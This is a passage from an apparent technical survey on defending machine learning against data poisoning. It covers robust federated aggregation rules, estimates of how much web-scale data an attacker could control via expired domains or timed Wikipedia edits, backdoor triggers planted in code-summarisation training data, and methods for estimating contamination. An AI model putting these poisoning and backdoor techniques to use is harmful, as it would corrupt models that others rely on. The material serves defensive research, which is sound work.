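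Two malicious clients can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update, which moves the average far from the honest updates. The other sends an update at the new average, which the rule picks because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Let n now be the number of clients and f the largest number that may be malicious. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and then uses the update with the lowest total. Their guarantee requires

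2f + 2 < n,

which is slightly stricter than an honest majority. It allows three malicious clients out of ten, or 48 out of 100.

With ten clients and f = 3, the server scores each update by its distance to its five nearest neighbours. At most two of a malicious update's neighbours are also malicious, so at least three are honest. It can get a low score only by being close to honest updates, which limits the harm it can do. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that counts one more neighbour and gives it a guarantee for any f below n/2.

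*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) combines updates one coordinate at a time, using either the median or the trimmed mean. The median can be computed without knowing f, but f must be below n/2, with some room for sampling error. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose an assumed bound b that is at least f/n and less than one half. In one test on handwritten digits, wrong labels on 5% of the clients reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with averaging, while accuracy with the median was 87.2%.

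If all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, the error can be very small. Suppose each has s samples and a share α of the clients is malicious. Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean's error is of order

α/√s + 1/√(sn),

leaving out logarithms and the effect of the number of coordinates. With 10,000 samples per client and 20% malicious clients, the first term is 0.002. If 20% of individual samples were poisoned instead, the error in estimating a Gaussian mean would be of order 0.2 standard deviations. The difference arises because each honest client averages many samples, so honest updates lie close together and a malicious one has little room to hide. (The next section discusses how many clients an attacker could realistically control.)

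### When honest clients disagree

Real clients often have different data, because data on phones reflect their owners' habits and hospitals serve different patients. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees assume honest updates cluster tightly around one mean, but that honest clients with different classes of data send updates that point in different directions.

An honest majority is then not enough to ensure a good model. Suppose there are 80 honest clients and 20 malicious ones. For one parameter, 49 honest clients send an update of 1 and the other 31 send 0, so the honest average is 0.61. The malicious clients all send 0. The server now has 51 zeros and 49 ones, so both the median and Krum return 0. This result does not reflect the updates from 49 honest clients, even though the malicious clients only copied the other 31. A trimmed mean that removes 20 values from each end returns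 0.48, which is closer to the honest average.

No rule can solve this problem completely. The server would receive the same updates if all 51 zeros were honest and 20 of the ones were malicious, and the honest average would then be 0.36. Because the server cannot distinguish the two cases, any rule risks an error of at least 0.12. More data per client would not help, because the clients' updates differ for reasons other than sampling error.

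Taking the median can discard honest clients' updates even when nobody is malicious. If 51 honest clients send 0 and 49 send 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.49. If the clients are hospitals, a defence that follows the majority may therefore produce a model that works badly for patients at unusual hospitals.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show that every rule has a worst-case error of at least √(f/(n − 2f)) times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their standard deviation around their own average. This formula is the same as for single samples with bounded variance, and it applies whether or not the clients differ. When they do differ, the spread is large, and so is the worst-case error.

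They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, and practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, they show that the error stays below about 1.6 times the spread for MultiKrum, when it averages 90 updates, and 2.6 times for Krum.

Errors can also build up during training. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds that one common type of rule has a bias that grows with both the differences between clients and the malicious share, and that compounds from round to round. The paper proposes a rule that is meant to withstand malicious clients up to about one half. *ProDiGy* (2025) likewise reports that existing defences work well when clients have similar data but become much weaker when they don't, because malicious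 updates are then harder to distinguish from honest ones. (Servers that hold trusted data or compare updates over time have further options, which a later section covers.)

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies small groups of hospitals, cites a result by Allouah and colleagues that differences between clients lower the effective breakdown point to well below one half. One remedy is bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in random groups of two or more before it applies a robust rule. The groups differ less from each other than single clients do, but one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so there must be more than twice as many groups as malicious clients. With six hospitals and one malicious client, the server can form three pairs, two of which are clean. With four hospitals it can form only two pairs, which is too few because one of them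 may be bad.

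## Where do the contamination figures come from, and what if they are wrong?

Most of the defences described so far need an assumed bound b. The researchers who tested them could usually supply the exact figure, because they had added the poison themselves. Someone with an untrusted dataset has to get b another way. They can follow convention, estimate how much of the data an attacker could reach, audit a sample, or tune the defence until it seems to work.

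### Convention

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues poison 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and many other tests of backdoor filters use rates within this range. These rates suit small research datasets. They amount to between 50 and 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, but in a dataset of 400 million images they would amount to between 400,000 and 40 million.

The poisoning rate used in a test can decide how good a defence looks. Wu and colleagues found that attack success against spectral signatures and activation clustering mostly rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the filters missed more poisoned samples. Against four defences that train the finished model further on clean data, attack success rose and then fell sharply. In one such case that they examined, the model backdoored with 5% poison already classified 99% of the clean images correctly,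 so further training hardly changed it. The model with 10% poison classified only 92% correctly, and further training changed it enough to weaken the backdoor. Anyone who tested this defence only at 10% would overrate it, and an attacker would do better by poisoning less.

Software for finding outliers turns the convention into a setting. One common method, the isolation forest, splits the data at random until each point stands alone, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. The widely used Python library scikit-learn includes a version called *IsolationForest*. Its documentation defines the "contamination" setting as the proportion of outliers in the data, which can be any number above 0 and up to 0.5. If the user enters 0.1, the software sets its cut-off to label about 10% of the training samples as outliers, whatever the data look like. Before version 0.22, 0.1 was also the default.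 The default is now "auto", which applies a fixed cut-off of −0.5 to scores that are near 0 for ordinary points and near −1 for outliers. The number of flagged samples then depends on the data, but the cut-off is still a convention.

PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, keeps the older default. PyOD's *API CheatSheet* gives a range strictly between 0 and 0.5, with 0.1 as the value for anyone who doesn't choose. On a clean dataset of 50,000 samples, that user would see about 5,000 flagged as outliers. The library's project page, *A Comprehensive and Scalable Python Library for Outlier Detection (Anomaly Detection)*, is frank about the usual practice, which it describes as guessing an arbitrary value. It points users to PyThresh, an add-on that sets the cut-off from the scores instead. (The next section looks at whether the data can supply the figure.)

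### What an attacker could reach

A defender can also ask how much of the data an attacker could realistically change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked this out for several large image datasets. Publishers often release such a dataset as a list of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. People who train on it download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put any image at its listed addresses.

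Carlini and colleagues found which domains in each list had expired and were for sale, then ranked them by price per image. Controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset cost $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000. The table shows the share of each dataset that a larger budget could buy.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
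|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the images. People also keep downloading the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

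They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of their attempts, the model put a chosen image into the wrong class that they had picked. The lowest rate in BackdoorBench is 400 times as high. (A later section discusses attacks that need a small number of samples however large the dataset is, including one with 250 documents.)

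A defender can't use 0.01% as b, because that is the share somebody with $60 could control, and b has to cover attackers with more money. The share of images on expired domains comes closer to an upper limit, but only for attacks that involve buying expired domains, and only at the time of measurement. Carlini and colleagues left out attackers who hack a website or tamper with unencrypted downloads.

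Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia shows how much the figure also depends on the denominator. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied. The researchers could usually predict that moment to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with records of how long past edits had survived, and estimate that at least 6.5% of English articles would enter the snapshot with a malicious edit if an attacker edited every one at the best time. For 35 other languages, the figure ranges from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they doubt that anyone could reach such rates in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users.

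English Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a large text dataset, but more than 75% of the words used to train the language model BERT. If the attacker rewrote whole articles of average length, the same 6.5% of articles would make up about 0.1% of the Pile and about 5% of BERT's training text.

Unlike conventional figures, estimates of reach point to ways of lowering ε. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the vandalism that moderators eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. After they reported the problem with expired domains, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, which let downloaders check whether an image has changed.

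### How many clients could an attacker control?

For federated learning, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* for an upper limit on the share of malicious clients. They find that earlier research on attacks meant to make the shared model worse in general assumed 20% to 50% malicious clients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a price of about $25 per phone, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion.

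Hacking other people's phones might be cheaper, but the attacker would have to hide from security software and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company behind the app might reach more than 10% of clients but could probably control the server too, and then no rule for combining updates would help.

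Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only changes the data on the devices, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and sends arbitrary updates. They took these limits from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from a count of hacked phones. The researchers also assume that the company can keep out fake accounts.

At these levels, even plain averaging held up fairly well, although a single malicious client can in theory set the average to anything. On a dataset of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent malicious updates. The losses were probably limited partly because the server uses only a few dozen clients in each round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a random group of 50 includes one about once in 200 rounds. A loss of ten percentage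 points is still serious, but simple defences such as limiting the size of each update largely prevented it. With these defences, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. The tests did not include backdoors, so they don't show that plain averaging is safe against them.

A small share of clients can also hold a large share of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a malicious client up to 100 times as much data as the average honest one. If 0.1% of clients had that much, they would hold about 9% of all samples. Limiting how much data each client can contribute prevents this imbalance, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found it a highly effective defence against poisoned data.

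None of this gives a usable percentage for a group of six hospitals or a hundred banks, where one malicious member is 17% or 1% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attacks are unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about the particular members, and the defender has to express it as zero, one, or perhaps two malicious clients.

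### Audits

An audit measures the data directly. Suppose an inspector checks m samples at random and finds no poison. If the true share is ε, the chance of this result is

(1 − ε)^m.

The chance falls to 5% when ε is about 3/m, so the inspector can say with 95% confidence that ε is no higher than that. A clean check of 300 samples gives a limit of about 1%. If one of the 300 is poisoned, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

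The limit of 3/m assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned sample they see. If they recognise only a share r of them, the limit becomes 3/(rm). *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which people could recognise only 4.45% of the poisoned code. The table compares an inspector who recognises that share with one who recognises all of it, at half a minute per sample.

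| Samples checked, none found bad | Working time | Limit on ε, perfect inspector | Limit on ε, inspector who spots 4.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 30,000 | 250 hours | 0.01% | 0.22% |
| 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours | 0.0001% | 0.0022% |

A few hours of auditing can therefore support the minority assumption, because even the weaker inspector can be confident by then that poisoned samples are well under half of the data. But a perfect inspector would need about three million checks, or more than 12 years of full-time work, to rule out a share of one in a million. The poisoned share in Carlini and colleagues' simulated attack was only 2.5 in a million.

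The limit also applies only to the data the inspector sampled from. If a dataset has ten equal classes, 300 random checks include about 30 from each, which limits the poison in any class to about 10%. A defender who filters class by class would need 300 checks per class to lower each limit to 1%. If the images are still on the web, an attacker can change them after an audit, so the inspector has to check the copy the developer will train on.

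Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison CC3M or LAION-400M. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one case by comparing what the images showed. A speculator had bought the domain and answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but their owners had only let their registrations lapse and re-encoded the images.

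LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images had changed, on 4.2 million domains. Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is useful evidence against a large attack of this kind, but it cannot exclude a small one. Even if they had chosen 3,000 domains at random, finding nothing malicious would show only that no more than 0.1% of the domains, or about 4,000, were malicious.

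### Tuning

Le and colleagues tuned spectral signatures by trying several settings and keeping the one that worked best. They used models that write short summaries of computer code. They planted triggers in the code, such as a line that never runs or a renamed variable, and gave every poisoned function the same false summary, which said that the function loads safely from disk.

Tran and colleagues' original filter removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples. Le and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that a defender knows the poisoning rate, so they remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also object that the results of existing defences vary with a rate that defenders usually don't know. But the fixed figures don't entirely avoid the problem, because Le and colleagues chose 15% as about 1.5 times the highest poisoning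 rate in their own tests (10%).

Le and colleagues also varied the model that computes the representations and the number of directions along which the filter scores samples, from 1 to 50. They tried the resulting 28 settings in nine attack scenarios: three kinds of trigger, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. Earlier studies of code models had usually scored samples along ten directions and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the true poisoning rate. Le and colleagues found this setting suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios. In one of those six, attack success was 0% with both the usual setting and the best one. In the other five, the best setting lowered attack success by between 1 and 96 percentage points.

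The largest gain came with 5% poison and a trigger made of randomly varied lines of dead code. After filtering, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with the usual setting, but only 4.29% of the time with the best setting. The best setting removed more than the 7.5% of the data that the usual rule would take out, but it could also use a different number of directions and a different model for the representations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much removing more data contributed.

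A defender also could not have picked the best setting in advance. Le and colleagues found it by retraining a model for each setting and measuring attack success, which required the trigger. A defender could stage a known attack on their own data and tune against that, but the result might not hold for an unknown attack. The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. With 1% poison, attack success averaged 11% when the filter used ten or more directions and 98% when it used three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poison, using fewer directions worked slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

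Le and colleagues suggest that a defender can roughly tell heavy poisoning from light by testing the model on held-out data from the same source and comparing its score with published results. In their tests, a model trained on clean data scored 17.7 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the reference summaries. With 10% of both training and test data poisoned, the score rose to about 26, because the model could predict the poisoned summaries, which were all the same sentence. With 1% poisoned, scores were between 17.4 and 19.5, too close to the clean result to be much use. The check would probably also miss an attack whose poisoned samples don't share an easily predicted answer.

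### When the figure is too low

If b is too low, the filter stops before it has removed all the poison. Averaged over all of Le and colleagues' scenarios and other settings, attack success was 78% after the filter removed 10% of the data and still 67% after it removed 15%, which was more than the poisoned share in every scenario. Even with a high b, the filter can remove all the poison only if it ranks the poisoned samples near the top. At 10% poison with the dead-code trigger, attack success stayed at or above 99% in all 28 settings.

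When the ranking is poor, raising b can increase the poisoned share of the remaining data. If 5% of the data are poisoned and a filter removes 15%, all of it clean, that share rises to 5.9%.

For backdoors, the amount of poison left behind matters more than the share caught. A filter that catches 90% of the poison leaves 0.1% of the original data poisoned if ε was 1%, but 1% if ε was 10%. Le and colleagues compared both measures with attack success across their tests. The share of poison caught had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence, while the share of the remaining data that was clean had one of 0.76. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly.)

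An attack can still succeed when filtering leaves very few poisoned samples. In a further test with a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, 1% of the training samples were poisoned. Filtering reduced this to about 0.09%, but the attack with a fixed trigger still succeeded every time. With the dead-code trigger, two settings each left about 0.04%, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one and 50% with the other. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that Le and colleagues used very few triggered test examples, so the exact percentages carry little weight.

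### When the figure is too high

If b is too high, the defender throws away good data. The loss in average performance is often small. In Le and colleagues' tests, removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average summary score only from 18.40 to 18.16, which a defender worried about backdoors may find acceptable. Müller and colleagues' tests of TRIM show that the loss isn't always small.

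Stricter defences can reduce accuracy far more. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules for combining updates on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients whose data differed and no attack. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and MultiKrum reached 86.2%. Krum, which keeps only one client's update and discards the rest, reached 46.9%.

Carlini and colleagues measured a similar loss from the hash check they recommend against attackers who buy expired domains. The check discards any image whose file has changed. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who applied the check would lose 62% of the available images to keep out an attacker who could have bought about 0.08% for $1,000. Site owners often resize or re-encode pictures, and the check cannot distinguish these changes from an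 attack. A looser comparison that ignored small changes would keep most of these images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to pass it.

A filter usually removes the samples that look most unusual, which can include rare but valid data, as with the genetic data from Europe. Suppose 1% of 100,000 samples are poisoned and a filter removes 15%. At least 14,000 of the 15,000 discarded samples are then clean. If 500 samples come from people who write in an uncommon dialect, and the filter scores them as unusual, it can remove all 500. The model's overall accuracy may hardly change, because only 0.5% of the test data come from that group, so a defender who watches only the average will not notice.

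Le and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with code, and that the length or complexity of a clean function can get it flagged. Their evidence is thin because they compared the flagged clean functions with poisoned ones, not with the clean functions that passed. The concern about web data is older than these filters. Carlini and colleagues quote Birhane and colleagues, who studied LAION-400M and warned that filtering without careful attention to context is likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences".

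## Can the contamination level be estimated from the data, or done without?

A defender who trusts none of these figures cannot work out ε from the dataset alone without further assumptions. Suppose a factory's records cover 1,000 parts, of which 900 passed a test and 100 failed. The records may be clean and 10% of parts really fail, or it may be that no part ever fails and an attacker wrote the 100 failures. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives essentially this example. More records would not help, because both explanations predict the same proportions. A defender who assumes only that poisoned records are a minority has to accept any failure rate from 0 to almost 20%. The rate would be almost 20% if nearly half of the records were poisoned and the attacker had marked all of those as passes.

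An odd cluster of images may likewise be poison or, like the cats in hats, a rare but plausible kind of photo. Poison that follows the same distribution as the clean data is statistically indistinguishable from it. Estimating ε therefore requires extra knowledge, which an attacker can try to undermine.

### Comparing the data with a trusted sample

Trusted data remove part of the ambiguity. Mixture proportion estimation uses a sample from a known source and a sample from a mixture to estimate how much of the mixture comes from that source. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) worked out when the two samples are enough to determine that proportion.

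| Kind of email | Trusted data | Untrusted data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 40% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Work | 30% | 27% | 0.9 |
| Newsletters | 20% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Receipts | 10% | 19% | 1.9 |

Clean emails can make up at most 90% of the untrusted data, because with any larger share, personal emails would exceed 36% of the data. So at least 10% of the data must be poisoned. In general, the largest possible clean share is the lowest ratio in the last column.

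If the attacker sent only receipts, ε is exactly 10%. But an attacker with ε = 20% could produce the same table by sending half receipts and half emails that copy the usual mix. In general, if a share γ of the poison follows the clean distribution, the method returns ε(1 − γ) instead of ε (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*).

The estimate is right only if γ is zero, a condition that later researchers call irreducibility. It holds whenever the poison lacks some kind of example that occurs in clean data, such as personal emails. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) points out that it can also hold when clean and poisoned data cover the same range. Two Gaussians with different means satisfy it unless the poisoned one is more spread out than the clean one. For example, if clean data has mean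 0 and standard deviation 1, and poison has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, γ is 42%, so the method would estimate 5.8% poison when the true level is 10%.

An attacker can break the condition by padding the poison with ordinary emails. This hides part of ε but helps the attacker little, because a model learns the same thing from the padding as from clean emails, and the estimate still covers the part of the poison that changes the distribution. Tampering with the trusted data helps the attacker more. If the trusted data contain the same extra receipts as the untrusted data, every ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero.

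### A lower bound but no upper bound

With finite data, any rule for flagging suspicious samples gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose a rule flags 2% of the trusted emails and 10% of the untrusted ones. Even if it flags every poisoned email, ε must be at least

(0.10 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 8.2%.

If each percentage could be off by one point because of sampling error, the bound drops to 6.2%. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that, under irreducibility, the best bound of this kind converges to the true ε as the defender collects more data and tries more flexible rules.

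They also prove that no method can give a useful upper bound that holds for every distribution, unless there are only finitely many kinds of sample. For example, poison could copy the clean data except that it leaves out one kind of email, which makes up a millionth of the clean data. Irreducibility holds, so ε is identifiable in principle. But 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain no email of that kind, so the untrusted data would look clean even at ε = 40%.

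Comparing the two samples can therefore prove that poison is present, but not that it is absent or rare. Most defences need b, an upper bound, which an audit can supply because an inspector judges each example separately. The lower bound from the comparison is also of little use against a small attack. If each percentage could be off by one point, the bound stays at zero until the rule flags over two percentage points more of the untrusted data than of the trusted data, and a backdoor may need far less poison than that.

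### Knowledge that can replace irreducibility

Zhu and colleagues show how a defender can correct the estimate when poison imitates clean data. If the defender traces the senders of some personal emails and finds that eight in nine are genuine, multiplying that fraction by the ratio for personal emails gives 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, so the clean share is 80% and ε is 20%. The same correction works for any kind of sample if the defender knows what share of it is clean. If the defender has only an upper limit on that share, the estimate of ε may still be too low, but given enough data it is no worse than the uncorrected estimate.

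The method was developed partly for radiation detectors. Background radiation covers all the energies that a source such as caesium-137 emits, so irreducibility fails, but physicists know enough about the background to bound its contribution at some energies. An attacker's behaviour is harder to bound in advance.

Knowing the distribution of the clean data can be enough to estimate the contamination level without a trusted sample. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) assumes that this distribution is known and that the contamination follows the same distribution, shifted by an unknown amount. Only one combination of contamination level and shift can then produce a given mixture. This is true even when more than half the data are contaminated, because the defender already knows where the clean data lie. The assumption of a single shift fits errors from a badly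 calibrated instrument better than deliberate poisoning, since an attacker can shift some poisoned points further than others.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Wrong labels create a similar mixture. The emails labelled "spam" are partly real spam and partly mislabelled legitimate mail. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses mixture proportion estimation for this problem and notes that the data don't determine the proportions without a condition such as irreducibility.

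One stricter condition is that the data contain anchor points, inputs whose true label is certain. Suppose every email with a particular phrase is spam. If 8% of the emails with this phrase are labelled "legitimate", the defender can estimate that 8% of all spam is mislabelled. This works only if all spam is equally likely to be mislabelled. An attacker who changes labels only on spam without the phrase brings the estimate down to zero.

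Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, needs no hand-picked anchor points. It trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts labels for the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among examples labelled with it. If an email is labelled "spam" but its predicted probability of being "legitimate" exceeds the threshold for that class, it counts as probably mislabelled. The counts for each pair of classes give the noise rates.

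The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but attackers choose individual examples. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 emails, an attacker could flip the labels of 250 of the 500 rare ones. The classifier would then give each label a probability of about 50% for any rare email. That is probably below both thresholds, so the method would count few errors. Backdoored examples should be even harder to count. The classifier learns the trigger from some poisoned samples and then confidently predicts the attacker's label for the others, so their labels look correct.

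### Estimating the share from clusters

In 2023, Perini, Bürkner and Klami proposed a Bayesian estimate of the contamination factor for outlier detectors that need it as a setting. They score each sample with several detectors, fit a mixture model to the scores, and calculate how likely each cluster is to consist of anomalies. This gives a probability distribution for ε instead of a single figure. An attacker can evade the method with samples that the detectors score as ordinary. A Bayesian method also cannot resolve the basic ambiguity. In the factory example, both explanations fit the records equally well, so seeing the records does not change the defender's odds between them.

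Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, look for mislabelled samples with neither trusted data nor an assumed bound. They use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter. The fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The penalty per parameter is half the logarithm of the number of samples, or about 4.9 for 18,000 emails. A cluster with 100 parameters is thus worth keeping only if it improves the fit by at least 490. The defence works as follows:

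1. Fit a mixture of clusters to each class, with the number of clusters that gives the best BIC.
2. For each cluster, find the samples that fit another class better and try moving them there. Then try either refitting the cluster to the remaining samples or deleting it.
3. Make the one change that improves BIC most, and repeat until no change helps.
4. Remove every sample that has ended up in a class other than its labelled one.

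In one test, Li and colleagues added 6,000 legitimate emails labelled "spam" to about 18,000 correctly labelled emails, so poison made up roughly a quarter of the dataset and 40% of the spam class. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, and the defence brought it back to 93%.

The share of samples removed could serve as a rough estimate of ε. On five classes of CIFAR-10 with 17% poison, the defence removed 93% of the poisoned images and 16% of the clean ones, or 29% of the dataset. The network still reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% without the defence. With no poison, the defence removed 2.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 4.7% of a set of handwritten digits.

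The method assumes that poisoned samples fit another class better than the one they are labelled with, and that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and mislabels only newsgroup posts close to the boundary between topics. The share of poison detected fell from 87% to 68%. With 12.5% of the posts poisoned, a defender would have estimated about 9%, compared with 12% when the poisoned posts were chosen at random. This attack also did less damage, leaving the undefended classifier with an accuracy of 78% to 79%, compared with 73% under the random attack. In a test with subtly altered but correctly labelled images, which are a harder case, the defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 93% to 46%.

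### Running the estimator at every level

A defender who wants a good estimate of a mean, and not ε itself, can avoid the problem. Many robust estimators come with a guarantee of the form "if b is at least ε, the error is at most f(b)", where f grows with b. The best choice would be b = ε. Jain and colleagues show how to do nearly as well without knowing ε:

1. Run the estimator on a grid of bounds, from the largest it can tolerate down to a very small one.
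2. Compare each answer with the answers for all larger bounds. Two answers agree if the distance between them is at most the sum of their guarantees, f(b) + f(b′).
3. Return the answer for the smallest bound that agrees with all the larger ones.

Suppose an object weighs 50 grams, ε is 10%, and f(b) is 20b grams.

| Bound b | Guarantee f(b) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 g | 53 g |
| 20% | 4 g | 51.5 g |
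| 10% | 2 g | 49 g |
| 5% | 1 g | 60 g |

The answers for 5% and 10% differ by 11 grams, but their guarantees allow a difference of only 3, so the defender rejects the answer for 5%. The answer for 10% agrees with the answers for both higher levels, so the defender reports it, which is 49 grams.

The error of this method is at most 3f(ε). To see why, suppose for simplicity that ε is on the grid:

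1. For any bound b that is at least ε, the answers for b and ε lie within f(b) and f(ε) of the truth, so they agree. The bound ε therefore passes the test, and the chosen bound is ε or smaller.
2. The answer for the chosen bound agrees with the answer for ε. Since the chosen bound is no larger than ε, the two answers are at most 2f(ε) apart.
3. The answer for ε is within f(ε) of the truth, so the chosen answer is within 3f(ε).

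In the example, 3f(ε) is 6 grams. If the answer for 5% had been 47 grams, it would have agreed with all the others, and the method would have returned it. The error would be 3 grams, within the guarantee even though 5% is below the true contamination. The chosen bound is therefore not an estimate of ε.

If ε falls between two grid points, the guarantee holds with the higher one in place of ε. With each bound 1.1 times the next, covering the range from 49% down to 0.1% takes about 65 runs, and the error is at most 3f(1.1ε) for any ε in this range. Halving the bound each time takes ten runs, but the error is then guaranteed only to be at most 3f(2ε). Jain and colleagues also describe a version with a factor of 2 instead of 3. This version finds the lowest level for which some point lies within f(b) of the answer for every bound b at or above that level, and returns such a point. No method that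 uses only the answers and their guarantees can achieve a smaller factor, but finding the point can be slow in many dimensions.

The approach resembles an older technique called Lepski's method, which Dalalyan and Minasyan use to make their estimator work without ε. The defender has to know f, including its constants. If f is too large, wrong answers for low bounds pass the test, and the guarantee of 3f(ε) is weaker. Sometimes f depends on another unknown quantity. For random networks, where the goal is to estimate how often two nodes are linked, Jain and colleagues first make a rough estimate with the largest possible bound and use it to calculate f. Backdoor filters usually have no such guarantee for the finished model, so a defender cannot simply run one with a grid of bounds and compare the results.

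The true ε must also be below the estimator's breakdown point. Dalalyan and Minasyan's guarantee, for example, requires ε to be below about 28%. If ε is 45%, no answer on the grid has a guarantee, and the answers could all agree and still be wrong. The grid method removes the need for a close bound on ε, but the defender must still assume that poisoned data are a minority, or make a stricter assumption.

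### When the spread is also unknown

For data with bounded variance, a defender can use the standard deviation σ in place of the contamination level ε. Jain and colleagues describe a simple method for single numbers that repeatedly removes the reading farthest from the mean until the spread is of order σ. Deshmukh and colleagues handle many dimensions by looking for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the variance in every direction below a fixed multiple of σ².

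A defender who knows ε or σ can thus get an error of order σ√ε. Jain and colleagues prove that a defender who knows neither cannot. Suppose 90% of the readings are 0 and 10% are 21. If the attacker added all the 21s, the clean readings are all 0, so σ = 0 and the true mean is 0. If all the data are clean, ε = 0 and the true mean is 2.1. The target error σ√ε is zero in both cases, so an estimator would have to return both 0 and 2.1 from the same data. Allowing an extra error of 1 does not help, because the estimate would have to be both at most 1 and at least 1.1.

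The grid method can't fix this because there are now two unknowns, ε and σ. It works for one unknown because the possible bounds have an order, and every bound above ε is safe. With two, a defender can lower the bound on either ε or σ, and may get two different answers that both look safe.

### The cost of not knowing the accuracy

The grid method returns a good answer, but the defender can't tell how good, because the guarantee, 3f(ε), depends on the unknown ε. Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with confidence intervals, which contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

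Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, work out what not knowing ε costs for a Gaussian mean under Huber contamination. They measure lengths in standard deviations. When the defender knows ε, the shortest possible interval has a length of order

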